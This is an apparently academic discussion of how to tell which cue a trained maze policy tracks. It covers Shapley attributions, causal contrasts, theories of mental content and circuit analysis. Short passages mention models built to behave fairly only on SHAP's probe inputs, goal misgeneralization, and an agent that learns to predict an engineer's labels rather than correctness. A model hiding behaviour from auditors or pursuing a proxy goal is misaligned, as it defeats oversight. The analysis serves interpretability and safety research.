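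### The formula and its axioms

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. A value function v gives the profit v(S) for every set S of employees. The marginal contribution of employee i to S is the increase in profit when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). With n employees, the Shapley value of i is

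φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. If the employees arrive in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. So φ(i) is the average marginal contribution of i over all possible orders. In the T-maze the cues take the place of the employees, and v(S) is the probability that the policy goes left when only the cues in S count as present.

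Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, list the four axioms that together allow only this formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between v with everyone present and v with nobody present.
- Symmetry: players who make the same marginal contribution to every set get the same share.
- Dummy player: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
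- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each.

Without all four axioms, other rules are possible. For example, an analyst could always add the pill before the floor and credit each cue with its marginal contribution in that order. This satisfies every axiom except symmetry, but if either cue alone is sufficient, the pill gets all the credit and the floor none. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, are more doubtful about additivity, since the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

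### Three rules with the same shares

For the pill p and the floor f, the formula reduces to

φ(p) = ½ [v(p) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(p, f) − v(f)].

The pill's Shapley value is the average of the gain from adding the pill to a bare maze and the loss from removing it when both cues are present. The table shows this value for a policy that needs at least one cue (an OR gate), one that needs both (an AND gate) and one in which each cue contributes half the effect.

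| Rule | No cue | Pill only | Floor only | Both | Share of each cue | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Additive | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

All three rules treat the two cues alike, so symmetry and efficiency alone force an equal split of the credit. The interaction, v(p, f) − v(p) − v(f) + v(∅), distinguishes the rules. It is negative when either cue can replace the other and positive when the policy needs both.

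The shares lose this information because they contain two numbers, while the value function contains three once v(∅) is known. Rearranging the formula gives

φ(p) = [v(p) − v(∅)] + ½ × interaction,

so each cue gets what it achieves alone plus half the interaction. In the OR gate, each cue achieves 1 alone and gives up ½ because the other could have done the same. The difference between the shares, φ(p) − φ(f), is just v(p) − v(f). A policy with a strong pathway for the pill and a weak one for the floor might have v(p) = 1, v(f) = 0.6 and v(p, f) = 1. Its shares are 0.7 and 0.3, the same as for an additive policy in which the pill contributes 0.7 and the floor 0.3. Yet losing the floor cue costs the redundant policy nothing and the additive one 0.3.

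The degree of responsibility does distinguish an OR gate from an AND gate. It is ½ for each cue in an OR gate and 1 for each cue in an AND gate, so the two values in an AND gate add up to twice the effect.

With more than two cues, the interaction between a pair can depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined in 1999, averages the pair's interaction over all sets S of other cues, with weights |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, where n is the number of cues. If each of three cues is sufficient on its own, every pair has an index of −½, although no pair interacts when the third cue is present.

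The interaction index is more informative for the policy that goes left if cues A and B both point left, or if C and D both do. Removing cues one at a time had no effect on that policy, and neither did showing them one at a time. Each cue has a Shapley value of ¼, so all four matter. The index is +⅔ for A and B, which shows that they work together, and −⅓ for A and C, which shows that they belong to alternative pairs.

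Agarwal, Dhamdhere and Sundararajan proposed another index in 2019, which assigns each cue only what it adds to a bare maze and assigns the rest to pairs of cues. The OR gate then gets 1 for the pill, 1 for the floor and −1 for the pair, and the AND gate gets 0, 0 and 1. These values still add up to the total effect, and the −1 shows that the OR gate's cues are redundant.

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in the 1960s as a measure of voting power, averages a player's marginal contribution over all sets of other players with equal weight. For two players its weights are the same as Shapley's, so it also gives ½ to each cue under all three rules. The two measures diverge as redundancy grows. If n cues are each sufficient, a cue adds something only when none of the others is present, which happens in one of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of other cues. Ten such cues get 1/512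 each on the Banzhaf index and 1/10 each on the Shapley value. The Banzhaf shares need not add up to the total effect, and they give heavily redundant cues almost no credit.

### Choosing the value function

The employees who stay at home contribute nothing, but a network always receives some input. To calculate v(p), the analyst has to decide what the policy sees in place of the floor. The common options for the T-maze are:

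- Absent cue: replace each missing cue with plain tiles or an empty arm, as in a removal test.
- Opposite cue: replace it with a cue that points right, as in a conflict test.
- Marginal expectation: replace it with the value from a randomly drawn training maze and average over the draws.
- Conditional expectation: average over the training mazes that agree with the cues that are present.

The table lists the pill's share and then the floor's share for each of the four constructed policies when both cues point left. Both cues point left in half of the training mazes and right in the other half.

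| Policy | Absent cue | Opposite cue | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 0.247, 0.247 | 0.493, 0.493 | 0.247, 0.247 | 0.247, 0.247 |
| Pill-first | 0.247, 0.247 | 0.987, 0 | 0.493, 0 | 0.247, 0.247 |
| Floor-first | 0.247, 0.247 | 0, 0.987 | 0, 0.493 | 0.247, 0.247 |
| Pill-only | 0.493, 0 | 0.987, 0 | 0.493, 0 | 0.247, 0.247 |

In the column for absent cues, the policy goes left with probability 0.5 in a bare maze and 0.993 with both cues. For the three redundant policies, either cue alone also gives 0.993. The pill therefore adds 0.493 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.247. The floor's share is the same. For the pill-only policy, adding the floor never changes the probability, so the floor's share is zero.

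With the opposite cue as the baseline, the starting maze has both cues pointing right, and the total to divide is 0.987. The pill-first policy goes left whenever the pill points left, so the pill gets all of the credit. The pill-only policy has the same shares. Distinguishing all four policies requires both columns, as with the removal and conflict tests.

The marginal shares are half those for the opposite cue because in half of the draws, the replacement cues also point left. The replacement then changes nothing, so neither cue gets credit. In the other half, they point right, as in the opposite-cue case.

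The interaction also depends on the value function. With absent cues, it is −0.493 for the three redundant policies and 0 for pill-only. With opposite cues or marginal expectations, it is 0 for all four policies, so the redundancy doesn't show up. With conditional expectations, it is −0.493 for all four, including pill-only, which has no backup cue.

Conditional expectations can't separate the policies because they use only the policies' behaviour in training mazes, where all four behave identically. In those mazes, a sand floor predicts a left turn even for a policy that never uses the floor. The floor's share under this value function therefore measures how well the floor predicts the action, which corresponds to seeing a cue rather than setting it. The grass-sand experiment showed how misleading that can be.

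With absent cues as the baseline, an equal split means only that the pill alone and the floor alone have equal effects. It doesn't show whether the policy needs both cues, whether it can do without either, or which one it follows when they disagree. With opposite cues as the baseline, an equal split means that the policy is as likely to go left when only the pill points left as when only the floor does. An average over many mazes can also be equal because the policy follows the pill in half of them and the floor in the rest. With conditional expectations over training mazes in which the cues always agree, the split is equal whichever cue the policy uses.

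Like the interaction, the shares depend on the scale of the output. In the unclipped policy, each cue's share is 0.25 for the probability of going left and 1 for the internal sum g.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagreed for several years about which value function is right. The dispute grew out of SHAP, a method and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 for calculating Shapley values. They defined v with conditional expectations but approximated these with marginal ones, which are easier to calculate.

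Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Shapley values should use marginal expectations, which were meant as an approximation, instead of the conditional expectations in the definition. Their main example is nearly the same as pill-only. A model takes two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs the first. When both inputs are 1, conditional expectations give the unused second input a share of ¼, and marginal expectations give it zero.

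Their argument is causal. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever relations hold between the corresponding things in the world. Setting some inputs by intervention leaves the others at their usual distribution, so the expected output is the marginal expectation. In the maze, a common cause links the floor and the pill, but that link lies outside the network. The attribution should measure only the effect of changing the network's input. Janzing and colleagues therefore warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

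Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar view with a different argument. They argue that the uniqueness of the Shapley value means little when there are so many ways of turning a model into a game. The axioms constrain the shares for a given v but do not determine v. Because v can depend on a feature that the model ignores, the dummy axiom does not prevent unused features from getting credit. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it ignored seven of its ten features. Shapley values computed with conditional expectations still gave those seven non-zero shares.

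They found a second way that conditional expectations produce equal shares. If every value in an observation is unique in the data, as is likely with continuous measurements, conditioning on any one feature picks out that observation. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same share whatever the model does. Smoothing the data avoids this, but the shares then depend on the amount of smoothing.

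Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace missing features with the values of a single chosen baseline. They prove that only this version satisfies a longer list of axioms about the model itself. The analyst can also choose the baseline to fit the question. If a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, the baseline should have the same age as her, because she cannot change it. The columns for absent and opposite cues use two such baselines, and they answer different questions about the same turn.

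In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each value function suits a different purpose. They trained a model on loan data and let hypothetical applicants reset up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Predicted default risk fell much faster under interventional rankings, which here use marginal expectations, than under conditional rankings, because some of the features ranked highly by the conditional method aren't used by the model.

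In their other experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. The researchers were using the model only to learn about the biology.

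An attribution has to be true to the model to show which cue a policy tracks. The conditional shares could still help answer other questions, such as which features of the training mazes predict the policy's behaviour. An auditor might want to know this if she suspects that a policy without access to one cue has found a substitute for it.

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a catch-22, because marginal expectations avoid crediting unused features only by running the model on inputs it never met in training. In their example, a model has three features, and the third is always the product of the other two. Replacing the third with a random value creates an impossible input, and the model's output there may not show much about how it handles real ones. They also cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built discriminatory models that behave fairly on the unrealistic inputs SHAP uses,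 so that SHAP's explanations make them look fair. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) looks for a value function between marginal and conditional expectations.

The objection is weaker for the T-maze. A maze with sand and a pill on the right never occurs in training, but anyone can build one, and the designer wants to know what the policy would do in it. The objection remains strong when the replacement produces an input that could not occur, such as an image made of pixels from two different mazes.

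### Objections to dividing the credit at all

Kumar and colleagues also show that the shares depend on how the analyst counts the cues. Suppose a third cue, the colour of the walls, always agrees with the other two. Under conditional expectations, adding it to the list lowers the pill's share from 0.247 to 0.164, although the policy is the same. With absent cues, the pill's share in an OR gate drops from a half to a third if the analyst treats the floor's colour and texture as separate cues, each sufficient, and the floor's two properties together get two thirds. Someone could therefore make the proxy look more or less important by splitting or merging cues.

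One proposed fix, from Frye and colleagues (2019), uses causal knowledge to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so a cue that is merely a by-product of another gets no credit. This doesn't help in the T-maze, because neither the floor nor the pill causes the other.

Shapley values have a different problem with products. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is much larger than the others. The shares then depend on the function's form and hardly at all on the features' values.

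Kumar and colleagues take their last objection from an example by the philosopher Peter Lipton. Either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow long, but only at certain temperatures. Lipton thought the temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation, since it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues argue that this way of explaining conflicts with dividing a prediction among the three factors. In the simplest version, where the value is 1 if the wings grow long and 0 otherwise, the temperature gets ⅔ and each mutation ⅙. So the shares do favour the necessary condition, but you can't tell from them that the two mutations are interchangeable. The interaction index would show this.

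*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general objection about what anyone can infer from the shares. It considers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. When the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the share it would get from its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

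They then consider a user who wants to know how the model would respond to a slight change in one feature, for example whether it would respond at all. They prove that, for any complete and linear method, no test based only on the shares is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Models with the same shares can respond in completely different ways, and the shares can also differ between models that respond identically.

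The constructed policies show both failures. When the baseline is a maze without cues, saturating and pill-first have identical shares, but fading the pill to half strength affects only pill-first. Pill-first and pill-only respond identically to any change in the pill's strength, or in the floor while the pill is in view, but the floor's share is 0.247 for pill-first and 0 for pill-only. The shares depend partly on what the policy does in a bare maze, which doesn't affect how it responds to a small change in a maze with both cues.

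The theorem requires that the inputs be continuous, or at least take many values, and that the baseline lie outside the range of changes the user asks about. The class of possible models must also be rich, as it is for neural networks, whereas most attribution methods work for linear models. Shapley values were designed to compare an input with a baseline, not to describe small changes, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that people use them for this anyway. They cite a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that the criteria for admitting patients had no effect on survival. They advise defining the question and then running the model many times on the inputs that bear on it. With two cues, that amounts to filling in the table of all nine settings, from which every figure in this section follows.

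*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that assign credit to groups. For a redundant pair, such a method would report that the pill and the floor together account for 0.493, without dividing the total between them.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with a logical standard of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some irreducible explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any were removed. The paper shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no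 functions with any number of variables. Irreducible explanations also distinguish rules that receive the same equal split. When each cue is either present or absent, an OR gate has two irreducible explanations, the pill and the floor, while an AND gate has one, which contains both cues.

### A rule built to detect redundancy

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) is designed to find features that are redundant once all the others are available. It takes the smallest of the marginal contributions in the Shapley formula instead of their average. A feature that adds nothing to some set of others therefore scores zero, however much it adds to other sets.

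Zheng and Raskutti illustrate this with a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ don't help predict the outcome. The Shapley values of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so all three look useful, but their minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1.

MinShap relies on null monotonicity, the condition that if a feature adds nothing to a set, it also adds nothing to any larger set. Under this condition, a feature's minimum contribution is zero exactly when it adds nothing to the set of all the others, which can also be tested by removing that feature from the full set. MinShap gives a more stable estimate because it combines evidence from many sets. In simulations with 20 features and a linear model that included some products, its selections had an average overlap of 0.98 between repeated runs, compared with 0.71 for leaving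 out one feature at a time.

The table shows what the definition gives for the three rules with two cues.

| Rule | Pill's contribution alone | Pill's contribution after the floor | Shapley value | MinShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The floor gets the same figures as the pill, so MinShap gives zero to both cues in an overdetermined pair. Removing the cues one at a time likewise gave the answer "neither" for agent C. The zeros are correct for what MinShap measures, since each cue is redundant given the other, but discarding both cues would be a mistake. Zheng and Raskutti note that selecting features one by one matches the smallest sufficient set only under standard assumptions that make this set unique. With an OR gate, the pill and the floor are each a smallest sufficient set, and MinShap selects neither.

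Both cues in an AND gate also get MinShap scores of zero, but for a different reason. The gate violates null monotonicity because the pill adds nothing to a bare maze but has its full effect when the floor cue is present. A positive Shapley value with a MinShap score of zero therefore indicates that two cues interact, but the analyst still has to check where the minimum occurs. It occurs when the other cue is present in an OR gate and when the other cue is absent in an AND gate.

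### Components inside a network, and the cost

An analyst can also divide credit among attention heads or channels, with v(S) as the output when she ablates every component outside S. The split again depends on how she counts players. Suppose eleven channels each carry enough of the pill's signal to determine the turn, and one channel carries enough of the floor's. Each channel gets 1/12, so the pill gets 11/12 in total, even though either cue alone determines the turn. Treating the eleven channels as one player restores the equal split, but she can do this only if she already knows which channels carry the pill.

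Calculating shares one layer at a time, as an extension of SHAP for deep networks does, can also give different shares for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi take the product of three inputs, each equal to 1, with zeros as the baseline. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, the layer-by-layer shares are ¼, ¼ and ½. If it starts with x₂ and x₃ instead, they are ½, ¼ and ¼. The Shapley value gives each input ⅓ when applied to the whole function. It depends only on the function and the baseline, so it can't distinguish a network in which the pill gates the floor from one with the same outputs in which the floor gates the pill.

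Zheng and Raskutti suggest applying MinShap to heads, circuits and other internal units, but have not yet tested it on large networks. They warn that strong redundancy and reconfiguration after an ablation, both of which occur in language models, may violate null monotonicity. Conditional co-ablation is closer to an interaction index.

An exact calculation requires computing v for every set of players, which is infeasible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Analysts therefore sample random orders and add the players one at a time, which takes n + 1 evaluations of v per order. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe faster methods for some kinds of model, such as linear models and decision trees, but each relies on assumptions about the model.

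Redundancy makes the sampling less efficient. If 144 heads were perfect copies of one another, a head would contribute only when it came first, which happens in one of every 144 orders. After 1,000 random orders, which take about 145,000 evaluations, the standard error of each head's estimated share would still be more than a third of the share itself.

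## Whether there is one variable the policy tracks

At full cue strength, the saturating and pill-first policies both still turn left when either cue is missing, and they differ only when the cues disagree. Whether the pill-first policy "tracks the pill" therefore depends on which of at least four meanings we give the question.

### Four readings of "tracks"

Someone investigating a single wrong turn wants to know what caused it. A designer about to deploy the policy in new mazes wants to know where it will go if the cues point in different directions. An auditor with a long list of cues may want to know each one's share of the effect. A researcher studying the network may want to know what an internal quantity such as g, the policy's leaning to the left, represents. The table gives answers to these questions for an agent that went left when both cues pointed left.

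| Question | Saturating | Pill-first |
|---|---|---|
| What caused this left turn? | The pair or each cue, depending on the definition | The pill |
| Where would the agent go if the cues disagreed? | Either way, half the time each | With the pill, 99.3% of the time |
| What is each cue's share, starting from a bare maze? | 0.247 each | 0.247 each |
| How often could a probe read each cue from g? | Pill 75%, floor 75% | Pill 100%, floor 50% |

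The last row assumes that the pill and the floor vary independently and that both are always present. In the saturating policy, g reveals both cues when they agree. When they disagree, g is 0, and a probe on g can predict each cue only at chance. In the pill-first policy, g is a copy of the pill cue.

Three of the four answers for the pill-first policy favour the pill. The shares are equal because they also include the floor's effect in a maze with no pill.

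The saturating policy favours neither cue, but a single cue can still cause an individual turn. Suppose the pill points left, the floor points right, and the agent goes left. Given the same random draw, the agent would almost certainly have gone right if the pill had pointed right, but would still have gone left if the floor had pointed left. So the pill caused this turn. When the agent goes right in the same maze, the floor is the cause.

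### The response table as the whole answer

One can avoid choosing among these readings by reporting only the table of responses. A trained policy's weights determine how likely each action is on any observation, so every row of the nine-row table has a definite entry. "The variable the policy tracks" is only a summary of those entries.

Describing a policy by a single cue loses a lot. A policy that treats left and right alike and follows the cues when they agree can still vary in other situations. When only one cue is present, it can follow that cue or guess, which gives two options for each cue. When the cues conflict, it can follow the pill, follow the floor or guess. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 policies, all of which earn the full reward in training. Only two of them, pill-only and floor-only, use one cue and always ignore the other. For the other ten, which include saturating, pill-first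 and floor-first, naming a single cue leaves out behaviour that a test would reveal. Real agents vary even more, since Brown and Young's agents valued colour and shape by degrees.

Naming one variable as the one a policy tracks can be accurate if the description also states the range of mazes it covers. For example, the pill-first policy tracks the pill in every maze that has one. This completely describes its behaviour in those mazes but does not cover mazes without a pill.

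An objection to relying on the table is that the analyst chose its rows. A table of colours and shapes would have missed the single colour channel that many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents relied on. But badly chosen rows leave evidence, as when changing a red line to a green one altered many of those agents' choices. An analyst who varies the images within a row can discover that the policy treats them differently. She can't be sure that she has varied them enough, but the policy is still a definite function that she knows incompletely.

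Two networks with identical response tables can also differ in which cue gates the other, and they could react differently to damage or retraining. A complete response table therefore shows how behaviour depends on the cues, but only partly shows how the network processes them.

### Causes relative to a contrast

Suppose Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) quotes Hitchcock's view that the question of whether her moderate smoking caused the cancer is incomplete. Moderate smoking causes lung cancer relative to not smoking, and prevents it relative to heavy smoking.

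Schaffer extended this idea to effects in 2005. On his view, a causal claim has the four-part form "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". As Montminy and Russo roughly put it in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (2015), he takes the claim to be true if e* would have occurred had c* occurred.

For the maze policies, let e be a reliable left turn (probability 0.993) and e* be anything less reliable. In the actual case, both cues point left.

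| Claim about the reliable left turn | Saturating | Pill-first |
|---|---|---|
| The pill pointing left rather than right caused it | True | True |
| The pill pointing left rather than being absent caused it | False | False |
| The floor pointing left rather than right caused it | True | False |
| The floor pointing left rather than being absent caused it | False | False |
| Both cues pointing left rather than both being absent caused it | True | True |

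The result "neither" from agent C's removal tests is therefore correct for the contrast between a cue's presence and its absence. It becomes a mistake only when someone drops that contrast and concludes that the cue doesn't matter.

James Woodward's interventionist theory, which treats causes as means of changing their effects, fits this use well because each row describes something an experimenter could do to the maze. In *Causation and contrast classes*, though, Robert Northcott argues that causation is well defined only if all of the alternatives to the cause would make the difference or none would. If the alternatives to a pill on the left are "right" and "absent", the pill-only policy meets this condition, because either change makes the turn less reliable. In the saturating policy, only one of these changes makes the turn less reliable, so "the pill caused the turn" has no definite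 truth value until someone chooses an alternative.

Montminy and Russo object to making causation depend on a contrast. On their view, c causes e if some relevant alteration of c would have led to a significantly different outcome. The circumstances and general human interests determine which alterations are relevant, regardless of what the speakers are discussing. Removing c altogether always counts as a relevant alteration. They also argue that defenders of contrasts sometimes change the circumstances of an example and mistake the result for an effect of the conversation.

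Their distinction between circumstances and conversation helps the contrastive view. If a policy will be used in mazes where pills are sometimes missing, the relevant contrast is the absence of pills, whatever the evaluator has in mind. Once she states a contrast, whether the claim is true depends on the network. Schaffer's *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010) argues that a court deciding liability similarly has to consider a specific alternative outcome, in which the plaintiff fared better.

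Montminy and Russo's alternative is also less informative for an evaluator. Reversing the pill makes a left turn less reliable in both the saturating and the pill-only policies. If reversal is a relevant alteration, the pill is a cause in both, although only the saturating policy can turn left without it. Montminy and Russo say their truth conditions would need revision for overdetermination and preemption, so they don't claim to cover these cases.

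Contrasts leave an old dispute about overdetermination unresolved. When both cues are present, removing either one alone makes no difference in the saturating policy, but removing both does. The rough test therefore counts only the pair as a cause, whereas Schaffer (2003) argued that each overdetermining cause is a cause by itself. Contrasts between cues also cannot identify a gate, because the weighted policy, a case of trumping, gives the same answers as pill-first in every row. *Trumping and contrastive causation* (Hitchcock 2011) analyzes trumping in contrastive terms and concludes that there is little reason to count it as preemption.

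### A disjunction or a common cause

The policy may track a single variable other than the two cues, such as the disjunction "the pill or the floor points left" or the type of world that determines both cues.

Philosophers who study how thoughts can be about things have faced the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* introduces the causal approach with a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph looks like both Judy and Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was involved in the right way in producing it. Similarly, a causal theory says that a mental symbol means *dog* because dogs cause it. But a fox seen in poor light can also cause the symbol, and in 1984 Jerry Fodor asked why the symbol should mean *dog* rather than *dog or fox*. If it means *dog or fox*, someone who takes a fox for a dog hasn't made a mistake.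 Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

The problem is harder for a policy. Foxes are rarely mistaken for dogs, but both cues in the T-maze were in view in every training episode. Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that only the causes that operate under normal conditions determine meaning. If normal conditions are those of training, they include both cues, so his proposal doesn't single out either one.

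Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if foxes didn't. In the saturating policy, disabling the connection from either cue leaves the other working, so neither depends on the other. The learning process might contain an asymmetry, because following the floor was rewarded only because of the pill. But Fodor meant a dependence that holds at the time, not one in the symbol's history. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) argue in *Robustness without asymmetry* that his solution fails even on its own terms.

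Other theories do look at history, and they disagree about the floor pathway. Fred Dretske held that learning can give an internal state the function of indicating something by recruiting it to control behaviour. During training, the floor signal indicated both sand and a pill on the left, so it could mean either. Karen Neander held that a perceptual state represents the visible features it evolved to respond to, which suggests that the floor signal represents sand. On Nicholas Shea's account, what a state represents depends on the correlation that most directly explains why the behaviour succeeded. Going left on sand succeeded because the pill was there, so the floor signal would represent the pill.

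A historical theory can also imply that two identical networks differ in what they represent. If someone typed in a trained policy's weights by hand, the copy would respond to every maze exactly as the original does, but its signals might represent nothing because the copy was never trained. A defender can reply that meaning is only supposed to explain what counts as an error, not to predict behaviour on its own.

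Whether a policy shows goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues define as capable pursuit of some other reward, depends on which goals an evaluator considers. In conflict mazes, the saturating policy reaches the pill half the time and the arm indicated by the floor half the time. If the evaluator considers only the pill and the floor as goals, the policy pursues neither capably, and its failure looks like a loss of capability. But if the evaluator also allows the goal "reach an arm that either cue indicates", every turn in a conflict maze achieves it, and the same behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization.

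The disjunction also describes the policies poorly. Saturating, pill-first and floor-first policies all follow the available cue when only one is present, and in a conflict maze either arm satisfies the disjunction, so it fits all three equally well. It does distinguish them from the pill-only policy, which guesses when only the floor cue is present.

The common cause is a better candidate for the tracked variable when the policy weighs evidence. Suppose each cue independently indicated the type of world with 99.3% accuracy. One cue pointing left would give odds of about 148 to 1 that the world is the left-hand type, and two would give about 22,000 to 1, a probability of 0.99995. Conflicting cues would give even odds. The unclipped policy, with g = p + f, goes left with exactly these probabilities, so it behaves as if it were estimating the type of world. The saturating policy doesn't, because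 a second full-strength cue pointing left doesn't raise its probability of going left.

Even so, the type of world affects the unclipped policy only through the two cues, so changing it while holding both cues fixed would not change the policy's action. The type of world starts a causal chain that runs through the floor, the image and the network's activations. We need a further reason to say that the policy tracks the type of world rather than a later link, such as that the type of world explains why the policy combines the cues as it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same difficulty about a symbol for dogs, since an image on the retina also causes the symbol.

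### No further fact

Daniel Dennett's work on meaning suggests that there is no further fact about which cue a policy really tracks once we have completed the response table, stated every contrast, traced both pathways and recorded the training history. He described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin that its mechanism can't distinguish from a quarter. Dennett held that the state that once detected quarters can come to detect the local coin because people now use it for that. On his view, no hidden meaning inside the machine could show that we had described it wrongly, and the same is true of frogs and people.

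Dennett's view allows for clear cases, though they are the strongest reason to doubt it. Agent A in the grass-sand maze, for example, clearly follows the floor. Dennett later argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. "Follows the floor" is a good description because it predicts nearly everything agent A does. "Follows the pill" predicts the saturating policy's behaviour when a pill is alone or agrees with the floor, but it is wrong in half of the conflicts. On this account, whether a policy tracks one variable is a matter of degree, and the response table shows the degree.

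Frances Egan defends a more limited claim in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*. She says that no available theory based on information or biological function is enough to pick out the precise content we assume mental representations have. Her claim leaves room for a better theory, whereas on Dennett's view there is no precise content for a theory to pick out. Hitchcock takes a middle position about causation that applies well here. He thinks the problem lies in the word "the" rather than in the word "objective". The causal relations between the cues and the action can all be objective without one of them being *the* one that "tracks" refers to.

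### What more testing would settle

When nobody has run the conflict test, it is wrong to say that there is no fact about which cue a policy tracks, because some of the uncertainty is ordinary ignorance.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as having goal-environment ambiguity between two goals if both make the same policies optimal under every distribution used in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues required only that every policy optimal for the proxy also be optimal for the true goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may produce any agent that is capable in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof requires that in some situation every policy that is best for the wrong goal does very badly on the intended one. Following the floor meets this condition,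 because in a conflict maze it always leads away from the pill. The disjunctive goal doesn't, because going to the pill also satisfies it.

This ambiguity is in the training environment, and the trained policy may still respond to conflicting cues in a definite way. Testing this takes only a few rollouts. Over ten rollouts with the pill on the left and the floor pointing right, the pill-first policy goes left every time with probability 0.93, compared with 0.001 for the saturating policy.

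Conflict tests are harder to build when evaluators can't tell where the cues disagree. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent trained on a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, and she can't identify that code herself. Someone else could plant subtle flaws and would then know the right answer, but planted flaws may not resemble the ones that matter. More tests would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

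Looking inside the network can settle further questions, such as whether the pill's signal gates the floor's, but it can also produce many explanations that all fit the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 possible assignments of logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the activations.

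Méloux and colleagues took just two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, where swapping activations changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted, and these included matches for both algorithms. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Since they knew every weight in these networks, missing data about the networks can't explain why they found more than one interpretation.

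Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In a maze where both cues point left, agent C's pill pathway and its floor pathway are each a perfect circuit, and these claims conflict only if an analyst calls one of them the only circuit. Testing the pathways on conflicting cues shows what each responds to, and a complete account includes both. Such testing helps less with the XOR network, because its task has only four input combinations and the circuits already reproduce them all, so choosing among them takes another criterion. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out, or accepting several explanations if they all predict and control the behaviour. Classical mechanics similarly has Lagrangian and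 Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

These were toy networks, but language models show a similar multiplicity. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find the circuits that five models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, use to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They varied how common the words were and ran the search three times in each condition, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, even between runs on words of the same frequency. But connections found with rare words also worked with common ones, and a core shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from a set of equivalent circuits.

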